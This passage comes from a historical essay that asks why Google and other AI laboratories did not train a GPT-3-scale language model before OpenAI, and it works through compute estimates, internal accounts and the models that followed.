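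The ideas T5 took from GPT-2 also seem to have been available elsewhere. Bryan McCann and others had turned ten language tasks into questions and answers in 2018, and Raffel and colleagues cited that work alongside GPT-2. GPT-2 could still have influenced T5, since the team built its training collection from web pages gathered in April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and also tested a collection modelled on GPT-2's. But T5 took its gap-filling exercise from BERT and its software for splitting up the model from Mesh-TensorFlow. OpenAI's largest influence on T5 may have come through BERT, which drew on GPT-1.

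It is easier to show that Meena's aim was independent of OpenAI than that its size was. Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le published a neural chatbot at Google in mid-2015, before OpenAI existed, and Le was one of Meena's developers. Meena's developers may have built a model larger than GPT-2 because OpenAI had built GPT-2. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* compares Meena's 2.6 billion parameters with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and its 341 gigabytes of text with GPT-2's 40. But it presents the decision to build a larger model as a way to address an older question about chatbots, whether simply making a network bigger could replace hand-built components.

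Information also passed from Google to OpenAI. The Meena paper thanks Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, for comments on a draft, so he probably knew about Meena before most people did. There is no sign that this affected GPT-3, but it makes it harder to treat the two companies as isolated from each other.

OpenAI's influence on Google is easier to see after GPT-3 appeared. The linguist Emily Bender told Quanta Magazine that Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, had seen people around her keep pushing for a bigger model because OpenAI's was bigger. This account is second-hand, and Gebru was worried about the trend.

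### Meena's compute and the four-month gap

Meena is the strongest evidence that Google could have trained a model like GPT-3 at about the same time. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* gives the details of its final training run, in December 2019. It used 1,024 TPU chips for 30 days, and each sustained 42.3 trillion operations a second:

1,024 × 42.3 × 10¹² × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP

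That is about 1,300 petaflop/s-days, or 36% of GPT-3's total and 1.7 times the compute OpenAI had used on its Dota team over ten months. When Google announced Meena in January 2020, OpenAI had not yet published a model that took as much compute.

The same machine, at the same speed, would have needed 84 days to perform as much arithmetic as GPT-3's training:

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (1,024 × 42.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.25 million seconds

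A model of GPT-3's size might have run less efficiently on these machines, and would have needed software to divide it among the chips. But Google had published such software in 2018 and could have used several of the machines at once to finish sooner, so hardware can't explain a delay of years.

Compute for Google's largest language models had also been rising quickly. Meena took about 210 times as much as BERT-Large, 14 months later. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, but at that pace Google would have matched GPT-3's compute within another three months, in early 2020. Google's next large models took less compute than Meena. GShard took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in April, and the Switch Transformer, a sparse language model with 1.5 trillion parameters, took 8.2 × 10²² in October. Google was making its models sparse, which let it add parameters with less compute.

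Meena's developers also used their compute in an unusual way. They went through their training text 164 times, so the model processed about 10 trillion tokens, over thirty times as many as GPT-3. They filled the memory of each TPU core with as large a model as they could and trained it for a month, apparently without dividing it between cores. By the ratio DeepMind later found, 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have been best spent on a much larger model:

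6 × N × 20N = 1.12 × 10²³, so N ≈ 31 billion

Google could have had a 31-billion-parameter model in January 2020 with the compute it used for Meena, if it had trained on general text and divided the model among its chips. That model would have been nearly twice as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, the largest dense language model before GPT-3. It would have been less capable than GPT-3, but examples in the prompt already noticeably improved results on many tests for OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model, which took about a fifth of Meena's compute.

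The four months between the announcements of Meena and GPT-3 separate two large training runs and are a poor guide to how long Google would have taken to produce a GPT-3. Google needed roughly three times the compute it used for Meena, which it could have found quickly. It also needed a different goal, and there is no obvious date by which it would have adopted one.

### What Meena lacked

Meena's developers had found their own reason to believe in scale. They asked people to judge whether each of the chatbot's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two scores. Across many versions of the model, perplexity explained 93% of the variation in this average in live conversations. The best version trained purely to predict the next token scored 72%. Additional filtering and better selection of replies raised this to 79%, while people scored 86%. *Towards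 a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* suggests that a chatbot might reach human-level scores if perplexity kept falling.

This resembles OpenAI's observation that better text prediction brought better results on tasks. But the Google team tied prediction to only one ability, conversation, and warned that the trend might not continue. It did not forecast what a larger model would achieve or how much compute it would take, whereas Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published forecasts of loss in the same month. For future work, the Google team suggested improving perplexity further and measuring humour, empathy, reasoning and question answering, but it gave no target for a next model.

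Meena was also badly suited to few-shot learning. It could take in at most 128 tokens of conversation, one-sixteenth of GPT-3's limit and too few for dozens of worked examples. It was trained only on chat messages, a much narrower range of text than GPT-3's. Its developers acknowledged that their fixed test conversations left out basic arithmetic and factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs. Meena may have picked up some general abilities anyway. In one conversation about cows attending Harvard, it replied that horses go to "Hayvard", a pun its developers could not find in the training data.

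Outsiders could not look for such abilities because Google did not release the model. OpenAI didn't release GPT-3 either, but it let selected researchers use it over the internet. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he had tried to expose GPT-3 as a "party trick" with logic questions and had to admit defeat. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on former doctoral students' projects and concluded that five years of work could now take a month. Facebook's researchers, who were building the rival chatbot BlenderBot, could not test Meena this way. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), they complained that Google had withheld the model, the fixed test conversations and the exact wording of the questions put to the judges. They did have some of Meena's conversation logs, in which Google employees knew which chatbot they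 were talking to and sometimes opened with "Hi Meena!"

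## Why did Google not train a GPT-3 first?

By January 2020 Google had trained Meena with more than a third as much compute as GPT-3 later used, and it had the network design, text and software for a larger model. People who worked there and close outside observers have given four explanations for why it didn't build one. Google's researchers may not have believed strongly enough in scale, or those who did may have lacked the authority to get enough computers. Managers may have worried too much about what a chatbot would say to the public. Or Google may have had sensible reasons to prefer other kinds of model.

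### Could Google afford it?

GPT-3 was expensive for a research project but not for a company of Google's size. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen estimated that the training run cost about $5 million, close to a figure from Chuan Li of the computing company Lambda. Branwen used list prices, so a large customer would have paid less. But the estimate covers only the final run, and the whole project must have cost much more.

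IBM reputedly spent over $5 million on the final version of Deep Blue, its 1997 chess computer. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, or about $5 million every nine minutes.

DeepMind had also used computing on this scale before. Its 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI later estimated that the training took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of GPT-3's 3,640. This is an outsider's estimate, but even if the true figure were half as large, DeepMind would have used about a quarter of GPT-3's compute on Go more than two years before GPT-3.

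Google also did not need to rent hardware. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in a talk at Stanford, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), that the company's own AI chips went back about 12 years and that very few companies had data centres on the same scale. The 1,024 chips that trained Meena could have done the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in 84 days, and four times as many chips could have done it in three weeks. These figures leave out failed runs and preliminary experiments.

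They also leave out competing demand for the chips. Branwen cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that supercomputers powerful enough for machine intelligence would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work, such as physics simulations. Google, likewise, would mostly have given up other work that its chips could have done. Noam Shazeer, the Google researcher behind much of its early work on large models, has recalled co-founder Larry Page saying that the company's largest cost was opportunity cost and its second-largest was taxes. The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) (roughly, "The father of the transformer leaves Google, and Altman waited ten years for him") relays the story, along with Shazeer's admission that he may have been misquoting Page for years.

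### Did Google's researchers believe in scale?

Branwen argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people, but did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as Sutskever, Amodei and others at OpenAI did. In Branwen's view, competitors could have copied GPT-3 fairly easily, but no amount of money or GPUs would give them "the courage of their convictions".

The argument is more valuable than most later explanations because it dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, made Google's choices look like a historic mistake. But Branwen was an outsider and an open advocate of scaling, and much of the evidence was the disdain that machine-learning researchers expressed on Twitter. Those researchers didn't necessarily decide how their companies used their computers.

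Branwen also pointed out that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, no one but OpenAI had produced a dense model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because within weeks DeepMind was training Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3 that it did not disclose for a year.

The essay's most useful evidence may be Branwen's surprise. Branwen had expected GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion parameters, and had suspected from the results of Meena, T5, Turing-NLG and other recent models that the gains from scale were starting to shrink and that going beyond 100 billion might be hard to justify. A manager at Google could have read these published results the same way in good faith, since even an enthusiast did.

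Brin's account largely agrees with Branwen's. At Stanford he said that Google "messed up" by underinvesting after it published the transformer paper, which it "didn't take ... all that seriously". He said that OpenAI had acted on "a super smart insight", with people from Google such as Sutskever.

Brin's account deserves some weight because he was a founder admitting a mistake and was well placed to know how seriously senior management took the research. But he was speaking eight years later, when everyone knew how valuable language models had become. Google had largely caught up by then, so the admission did little harm, and he went on to praise the company's chips, data centres and long history in neural networks. He also did not separate Google's failure to invest enough in computing from its being "too scared" to show chatbots to the public.

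Later in the same talk, Brin said that better algorithms had contributed more to AI over the past decade than larger computers. He compared algorithmic work to the main course and vegetables, and computing to the dessert that follows. Brin regretted spending too little on scale, but even he didn't hold OpenAI's version of the scaling hypothesis.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had long believed in larger neural networks. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, he said he wrote his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks across many processors. When he began working on neural networks at Google in late 2011, he revived some of those ideas because he felt the company should train larger networks. This is also a recollection, but Google's record supports it, since Dean's team built hardware and software that let many researchers train larger networks.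 OpenAI needed a narrower and riskier belief to put so much of its computing into one text predictor.

### DeepMind's search for algorithms

DeepMind had its own leaders and its own theory of how to build general intelligence, which Branwen called the "weak scaling hypothesis". On this view, researchers must first find the right algorithms for abilities such as memory, planning and exploration, often by studying how brains work. Each algorithm can then improve with scale. Computing power matters mainly because it helps researchers search for the algorithms.

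This outlook explains why DeepMind spent so heavily on AlphaGo Zero but didn't try the same thing with text. DeepMind was willing to scale up a method once it clearly worked on a hard problem, as it did for Go and later for the video game StarCraft. Otherwise, its researchers made gradual progress on Atari games and simulated worlds. One result was Agent57, which combined many separate techniques to play Atari games.

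Go was also a good use of computing power because the program could generate as many practice games as it needed, and anyone could see whether it won. There was no such test for a text predictor, whose loss might keep falling without the model ever learning to reason. Branwen admitted finding the theoretical case for pretraining unconvincing before GPT-3.

OpenAI also had less to lose than DeepMind. DeepMind had Google's money, a large staff and years of work invested in its approach, so it could be patient. OpenAI could never have outspent DeepMind on the same approach. Branwen argued that a failed bet on scale would have left OpenAI no worse off, since it would have ended up unimportant anyway. So OpenAI might have bet on scale even if its leaders and DeepMind's had agreed about the odds.

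Branwen's description fits DeepMind's projects well, but it is an outsider's reconstruction. Branwen applies it mainly to Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time, and was less sure that it fit Shane Legg, another founder, who had long expected growing computing power to drive AI forward.

Branwen also thought that OpenAI's rivals were too set in their views to change course before it was too late. But DeepMind trained Gopher about six months after the GPT-3 paper. Either GPT-3 changed its leaders' minds quickly, or they were already more open to large language models than Branwen thought. In the first case, a lack of belief had held DeepMind back until it saw another laboratory succeed. Branwen makes a similar point by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the atomic bomb. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

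### Persuading twenty colleagues

David Luan blames how Google divided up its computers. He was roughly OpenAI's thirtieth employee and became its head of engineering, then led Google's language-model work for a year before founding the start-up Adept in 2022. He described both companies in the Latent Space episode *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*.

Luan said that he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3. Google had the computing power and the people who had invented the underlying technology. Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model. Luan assumed that OpenAI was duplicating Shazeer's work and that Google would probably finish first.

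At Google, Luan learned about the Brain Credit Marketplace. Each researcher received credits and used them to buy time on chips, at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade "like 19 or 20" colleagues not to do their own work. Luan thinks Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, and would then have beaten OpenAI easily.

A simple calculation shows how much such a system can hold back a large project. Suppose a researcher needs the agreement of 19 particular colleagues, each of whom independently has a 90% chance of saying yes. The chance that all of them agree is

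0.9¹⁹ ≈ 14%

A single manager who had the authority to decide, and was only 50% likely to approve, would be a much better prospect.

A refusal matters less in a real laboratory, because the researcher can ask somebody else. *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), a post on the blog Modern Descartes by a researcher whom Google had laid off, describes Brain as one of several industry laboratories with hundreds of machine-learning researchers, so 20 people would have been a small fraction of the staff. If conviction had been common at Brain, 20 believers could have pooled their credits. Luan's story is therefore hard to explain without some shortage of belief as well.

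Even researchers who thought Shazeer was probably right may have had good reasons to keep their compute credits. Modern Descartes reports that Google for some time tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work. A researcher who gave up chips would have given up experiments, and perhaps a paper, so that somebody else could build a famous model.

Luan's account has other weaknesses. He joined Google after leaving OpenAI, so he was not there to see its marketplace while OpenAI was building GPT-3. He concludes that OpenAI won because it "took big swings" and focused, which reflects well on both his former employer and start-ups like the one he runs. Google did give Meena 1,024 chips for a month. A general model of GPT-3's size would have needed the same machine for nearly three months, which is a lot to ask of colleagues but not obviously impossible.

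When the hosts of Latent Space put Luan's explanation to Dean in 2026, he said that he "would somewhat agree". He added that he had once written a one-page memo calling it stupid for Google to split its computing, people and ideas among separate projects. His partial agreement carries some weight because he had run the research organisation that Luan was criticising. But he wrote the memo after the period in question. His examples included DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, and the memo led to Gemini, the model family that Google Brain and DeepMind built together. The memo is evidence that divided resources were a lasting problem at Google, but not that they stopped a particular project in 2019.

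More recently, Google's founders have themselves pushed to concentrate resources. In early 2026, Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on Gemini, and the magazine credited the founders' return with helping to commit the resources that the largest models needed. Hassabis had good reason to praise the founders, and these remarks weren't about GPT-3, but they describe the kind of backing that Luan thought Shazeer should have had.

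Brain had a bottom-up culture in which researchers chose their own projects. This made a giant project difficult, but Modern Descartes argues that it probably also produced breakthroughs such as the transformer. A manager with the power to stop 20 projects in 2019 might also have stopped projects in 2016, perhaps ones that should have continued.

DeepMind provides a partial test of Luan's explanation. The same researcher described DeepMind's culture as top-down, and AlphaGo Zero shows that the company could assign a great deal of computing to one project. Yet it did not train a large language model before GPT-3 either, and central authority helps little if the people who hold it would rather work on something else.

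### Fear of what a chatbot might say

Google's caution about its products is the best-documented of the four explanations. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* tells the story of Meena using accounts from current and former employees. Business Insider credits the same reporting to *The Wall Street Journal*.

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project in about 2018. Some employees were worried from the beginning, because in 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. Google had also adopted AI principles in 2018, after staff protested over a contract to help the US military analyse drone video. These included requirements that its systems avoid unfair bias and be "built and tested for safety".

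After Google described its chatbot Meena in January 2020, the team wanted to release it, if only to a limited group, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager for the chatbot until 2020, said they decided it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews, which had ruled out wider release for various reasons. He added that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day.

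These decisions were about releasing a model that Google had already trained, and they did not stop the team from enlarging it. Shazeer joined the project, which became LaMDA, and the team gave the model more data and computing power. OpenAI also withheld the full version of GPT-2 out of caution for much of 2019, but it went on to train GPT-3.

Caution could still have affected training indirectly, by making a larger model seem less valuable. In the condition p × V > C, the value V depends on what a company is willing to do with the model. A team at Google that expected lawyers and managers to block its chatbot had less reason to ask for three months on a thousand chips. OpenAI planned to sell access to its model and had no search business to protect. This effect is plausible, but no one in these accounts describes a manager turning down a training run for this reason.

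### A preference for models that Google could use

Google had been making money from language models for well over a decade, and that experience led it to favour models that were cheap to run. Gilbert and Rosenthal (2025) trace this work to about 2001 in *Google*, an episode of their business-history podcast *Acquired*. Georges Harik, one of Google's first ten employees, suggested to Shazeer over lunch that compressing data amounts to understanding it. The two dropped their other work and began calculating which words were likely to follow which.

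Their first product was the "did you mean" spelling correction in Google's search engine. They then built a larger model called Phil. In 2003 Dean used it to match advertisements to the content of other companies' web pages, and by the middle of the decade it was apparently using 15% of Google's data-centre capacity. Gilbert and Rosenthal took the story of the lunch from Steven Levy's book *In the Plex*. The products are real, though the 15% figure sounds like company lore.

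Google's translation team had a similar experience in about 2007. It had built a model from two trillion words and won a US government competition with it, but the model took 12 hours to translate a sentence. The team regarded it as research that could never become a product. Dean spent several months redesigning the system to process the words in parallel, which cut the time to 100 milliseconds. Google put the model into Translate only after that. People with this history would naturally ask how much a large model costs to run each time somebody uses it.

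Google Brain was working on sparse models such as GShard, which need less compute than dense models of the same size because each token passes through only a small part of the network. Branwen thought that Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on something as speculative as GPT-3, and that it worked on GShard mainly because it expected to use something like it in Translate. Branwen also doubted that sparse models learned the same interesting things as dense ones with the same number of parameters.

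Google's early preference for sparse models looks technically sounder now than it did to Branwen in 2020. *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), an article in the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, criticised smaller companies for still using dense models and recommended the sparse designs of leading laboratories, including OpenAI.

Google's preference for sparse models explains the form of its models much better than it explains how little compute it used on each run. A company can use a more efficient design to save compute or to get a better model from the same amount. Google mostly saved compute. Its sparse models of 2020 used less than Meena had, and much less than GPT-3. A sparse design also didn't require Google to build a translation system instead of a general text predictor.

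### Noam Shazeer

Shazeer's career is relevant to all four explanations because he plainly believed in large language models and worked for the company with the most computing power. He joined Google in December 2000, left in 2009 and returned in 2012. According to Huxiu, he returned after visiting Google for lunch with his wife, who worked there. He happened to sit near Dean and the early Google Brain team, and became interested in their work.

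On Luan's account, Shazeer wanted to build something like GPT-3 and could not get the chips. "He clearly wanted it too," Luan said. But Luan was at OpenAI at the time and inferred this from a talk and from Shazeer's research. He did not say whether Shazeer's trillion-parameter model would have been dense or sparse, and the difference is enormous. A dense one trained on as much text as GPT-3 would take

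6 × 10¹² × 300 × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or nearly six times GPT-3's total. The Switch Transformer, a sparse model that Shazeer helped design and Google trained in October 2020, had 1.5 trillion parameters and took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Shazeer had worked on sparse models since at least 2017, so he may have meant something like this. If so, Google did build the model he wanted, only a few months after GPT-3.

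The other evidence of Shazeer's belief is an internal memo titled "Meena Eats the World", which Patel and Nishball described in August 2023 without naming a source. They wrote that Shazeer predicted language models would become part of people's lives in many ways and come to use most of the world's computing power. By their account, key decision-makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it. The same article claims that GPT-3 took more than 4,000 times as much compute as Meena, but by the developers' own figures, the ratio was below three. The article's details therefore need support from other sources.

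A better source is Kruppa and Thomas's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024. According to a summary in International Business Times, *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, people familiar with the memo told the newspaper that Shazeer expected the chatbot to replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Two publications have reported that the memo exists, but Google has not published the text.

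Both versions describe a forecast of how people would use chatbots, and neither mentions a request for computers or a plan to train a larger general model. The memo also came after Meena, when OpenAI's work on GPT-3 was well under way or nearly finished. Although the memo is strong evidence that somebody at Google saw how valuable the technology could be, it does little to show that Google turned down a GPT-3.

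Shazeer's departure raises a similar doubt. He and De Freitas left in late 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot company. Fox Business reports that Google's reluctance to release LaMDA had frustrated them, and that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked them to stay but would not promise a release. Fortune (2026) and Huxiu also say that Shazeer left because Google would not release a chatbot. None of the three reports mentions a dispute over chips. Either Luan noticed something that the reporters missed, or the lack of computing power troubled Shazeer less than Luan supposed.

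In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, about 540 times Branwen's estimate of the cost of GPT-3's training run, to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and some of his team. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, but on 17 June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI to lead its research on new network designs, as Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began.

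The high price and the hiring contest reflect how companies valued Shazeer once chatbots had become a huge business. In 2019 and 2020 he was one senior engineer among many, with a good record and an unusual opinion.

Shazeer's case shows that people outside OpenAI also believed in very large language models, but it does not show that such people were common. If Patel and Nishball are right about how decision-makers reacted to the memo, few of the managers who could have given Shazeer the chips shared his conviction. Google lacked a believer with authority, and it could have gained one by promoting Shazeer or by persuading Dean, Pichai or Brin.

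### If Sutskever and Amodei had stayed at Google

If Sutskever and Amodei had stayed at Google, they would have faced the same system as Shazeer. He had first joined the company in 2000, had helped invent the transformer, and had already built language models that earned Google money. It is hard to see why Google would have given Amodei, who spent ten months there, computers that it did not give Shazeer.

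Sutskever would have had a better chance. His 2012 work on image recognition had helped start the deep learning boom, and Dean had believed in larger networks for even longer. Sutskever, Dean and Shazeer might have formed the core of a group large enough to pool its credits, but they would still have needed perhaps 17 more people at Brain, or the support of someone above Brain. At OpenAI, Amodei got more than half of the company's computing for GPT-3.

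They might also have had different goals at Google. Amodei's theory of scale did not single out language. He and Sutskever came to favour language at OpenAI, after Radford's experiments on product reviews and books went well. Radford might never have run those experiments at Google. Shazeer could have drawn the group towards sparse models, and Dean's experience with Translate could have led them to ask early what the model would cost to run.

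A first training run with as much compute as Meena's seems realistic, since a team at Google did get that much in December 2019. The same compute would have been enough to train a dense model of about 30 billion parameters on general text. Sutskever and Amodei could then have taken the results to Dean or Brin and asked for three times as much compute.

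## What did other laboratories do before and after GPT-3?

OpenAI had potential rivals besides Google. Between July 2019 and April 2020, Nvidia, Microsoft, Salesforce and Facebook all announced large language models, and DeepMind started work on one. After May 2020, companies in at least five countries built models of about GPT-3's size. The earlier models are better evidence of what would have happened without GPT-3, though most of them borrowed something from OpenAI's previous work.

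### Nvidia enlarges GPT-2

Nvidia makes the GPUs on which most laboratories train neural networks, so it profits when they train larger ones. Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia built Megatron-LM so that researchers could train models too large for one GPU's memory. Google's Mesh-TensorFlow already allowed this, but developers had to rewrite their models in its language. Nvidia's method needed only a few additions to ordinary code.

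The method divides the arithmetic inside each layer. One part of a transformer layer multiplies its input X by a table of parameters A, applies a fixed function f to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies them by a second table B. With two GPUs, each one stores half the columns of A and the matching rows of B:

output = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each GPU computes one term, and they exchange results only to add them up. If Nvidia had split A by rows instead, the GPUs would have had to communicate before applying f, because f(a + b) is not the same as f(a) + f(b).

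Nvidia trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs for about nine days, with each copy of the model split across eight GPUs. Shoeybi and colleagues described the model as similar to GPT-2. Their training text included a public imitation of the web collection used to train GPT-2.

Nvidia's team also enlarged Google's BERT, to 3.9 billion parameters. Other researchers had found that BERT got worse beyond its original size, and the team fixed this by changing the order of two steps in each layer. Since the team enlarged both the BERT and GPT-2 designs, the software was probably its main purpose, and Nvidia would have found something to enlarge without GPT-2. But it might then have chosen only gap-filling models like BERT. The team tested the GPT-2-style models only on predicting text, so it was not looking for the general abilities that interested OpenAI.

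Nvidia's machine sustained 15.1 petaflop/s. At that speed, GPT-3's training would have taken

3,640 petaflop/s-days ÷ 15.1 petaflop/s ≈ 241 days

Nvidia could have used more GPUs. Shoeybi and colleagues thought further scaling was promising, but expected that models above 16 billion parameters would need another way of dividing the work between machines. They did not announce a plan to build a model that large.

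### Microsoft follows Nvidia

Microsoft doubled Nvidia's parameter count with Turing-NLG, which it announced on 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). In its announcement, *Turing-NLG*, Microsoft cited the trend that larger language models do better. It wanted to summarise emails and documents for Office users and to answer questions in full sentences instead of quoting a web page. In an argument close to OpenAI's, it also said that training one large model and sharing it among many tasks was more efficient than training a new model for each task.

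Microsoft trained the model with Nvidia's software and copied Megatron-LM's training schedule so that it could compare the two. That schedule comes to about 157 billion tokens, so the six-operations rule gives

6 × 17 billion × 157 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

or about 5% of GPT-3's compute. Microsoft had also written its own software, DeepSpeed, which cut the number of GPUs it needed from 1,024 to 256. A run of this size was therefore within reach of many companies.

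In a later version of their paper, Shoeybi and colleagues called Turing-NLG a GPT-2 model with 17 billion parameters. Its design came from OpenAI through Nvidia.

Microsoft had also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI seven months earlier. This makes it hard to treat Microsoft as an independent laboratory, though when it announced its model it credited Nvidia and its own engineers, and didn't mention help from OpenAI. The investment may have made Microsoft less likely to build a GPT-3 itself, since it was already supplying the computers for OpenAI's. Without OpenAI, the company would have had that money and a research group that wanted larger models. So Microsoft stopping at 17 billion parameters in early 2020 is weak evidence that it would have stopped there without OpenAI.

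### Salesforce and Facebook

Salesforce, a business software company, announced CTRL in September 2019. It had 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2, and also predicted text from left to right. The researchers wanted more control over what such a model writes, so they trained it on texts labeled by style or source. A user could then request a product review, for example, by starting the prompt with that label. Salesforce published the full model two months before OpenAI released all of GPT-2. CTRL was a response to models like GPT-2, and adding this control didn't require a much larger model.

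Facebook's RoBERTa was a retrained BERT. Its developers suspected that Google had stopped training BERT too early. They kept the design and made the model only slightly larger, at 355 million parameters, but they used far more compute than Google had and got much better results. They drew more on Google's work than on OpenAI's, although part of their training text imitated the collection used to train GPT-2.

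Facebook released BlenderBot, a chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters, in April 2020 as an answer to Google's Meena. Its developers argued that size was not enough, and fine-tuned it on conversations that showed knowledge, empathy and a consistent personality. They believed in scale enough to build one of the largest models of the time, but put much of their effort into improvements other than size.

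None of these companies is known to have planned a dense model of 100 billion parameters before GPT-3. They made larger models when they needed them for a product, a piece of software or a comparison with a rival, and a model far smaller than GPT-3 was enough for each purpose.

### Gopher and Geoffrey Irving

DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper, but the project seems to have originated before the paper.

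The evidence comes from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher whom Rae and colleagues credit with helping to design Gopher and its training. According to *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from the AI safety organisation LawZero, he worked at Google Brain and then led a team at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind. He joined DeepMind in October 2019. Irving later wrote to a researcher studying how models like GPT-3 spread that people who worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

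They wanted large language models for safety research. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in ordinary language and a person judges between them. The hope is that this would let people supervise an AI on problems too hard for them to solve alone. Other proposals have AI systems break a hard task into smaller pieces that a person can check. All of these proposals need a model that can follow a complicated discussion. Rae and colleagues name safety as a central reason for their work.

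Irving's account is evidence for convergence because the project began at least several months before OpenAI published GPT-3, at another company and for a different reason. DeepMind needed to believe only that larger models would be good enough at language to make the safety research possible, not that scaling was enough to produce general intelligence. Even after training Gopher, Rae and colleagues reported large gains from scale in reading comprehension and fact-checking but much smaller ones in mathematics and logic, so a laboratory could evidently build such a model while doubting the scaling hypothesis.

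The same account is evidence for OpenAI's influence. Irving had just come from OpenAI, where researchers had developed several of these safety proposals, and he may have known something of its plans for larger models. Gopher used GPT-2's design with two changes, to how the network rescales numbers between layers and how it represents the positions of words. DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, though it had collected almost eight times that much text. DeepMind seems to have chosen that number to make Gopher comparable with GPT-3. This left Gopher with too little training data for its size, an imbalance DeepMind later corrected in Chinchilla.

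How much Gopher depended on OpenAI therefore varies with what we imagine happening instead. If OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2, Irving could still have moved to DeepMind and the project could still have begun. If nobody had founded OpenAI, Irving might have stayed at Google Brain, and DeepMind might not have had this reason to want a large language model.

Irving also did not say how large a model the team originally planned. "Scaling up" could have meant a model of 10 billion parameters, which a research team can start on without asking for the 4,096 chips that Gopher eventually used. The team would need an organisational push to get that many. I think the most natural reading is that DeepMind would have built a fairly large language model anyway, and that GPT-3 made it larger or earlier. Irving did not specify whether the push came from rumours about GPT-3, the paper or the publicity that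 followed.

*Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced Gopher on 8 December 2021, after several other companies had published models of similar size.

### The followers of 2021 and 2022

The table lists the best-known of these models and two from 2022. The sizes of Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG are from Rae and colleagues, and PaLM's is from *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023). The dates are announcement dates.

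| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PanGu-alpha | Huawei (China) | 200 billion | 11 |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 billion | 12 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | 15 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia (US) | 530 billion | 17 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google (US) | 540 billion | 23 |
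| May 2022 | OPT | Meta, formerly Facebook (US) | 175 billion | 24 |

Several of these models are close in size to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Companies working independently, with different budgets and amounts of text, would be unlikely to settle on 175, 178, 200 and 204 billion. Meta matched GPT-3's size exactly because its researchers set out to reproduce the model and share the result with other researchers. Despite its similar size, Huawei's PanGu-alpha does not count as a GPT-3-like model by the compute definition, because Huawei trained it on much less text than OpenAI used.

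Some of the laboratories that followed OpenAI had their own reasons to build large models. GPT-3 was trained mostly on English text, so Huawei built a Chinese model and Naver built a Korean one. AI21 Labs and Meta built on Megatron-LM, software that Nvidia had published in 2019 to help people train larger versions of GPT-2 and BERT. Megatron-LM would have made large models easier to train even without GPT-3.

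PaLM was a change of direction for Google, whose largest language models of 2020 had been sparse. PaLM was dense, predicted text from left to right and could learn from examples in the prompt. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, which works out at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. Shazeer, Narang from the Baidu scaling paper, and Devlin, who had led BERT, co-wrote the PaLM paper, as did Luan, who had been at OpenAI during its work on GPT-3. Google had most of the people it needed before 2020, but by the time they built a model in OpenAI's style, they had OpenAI's example and one of its former managers.

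### Wiener's argument

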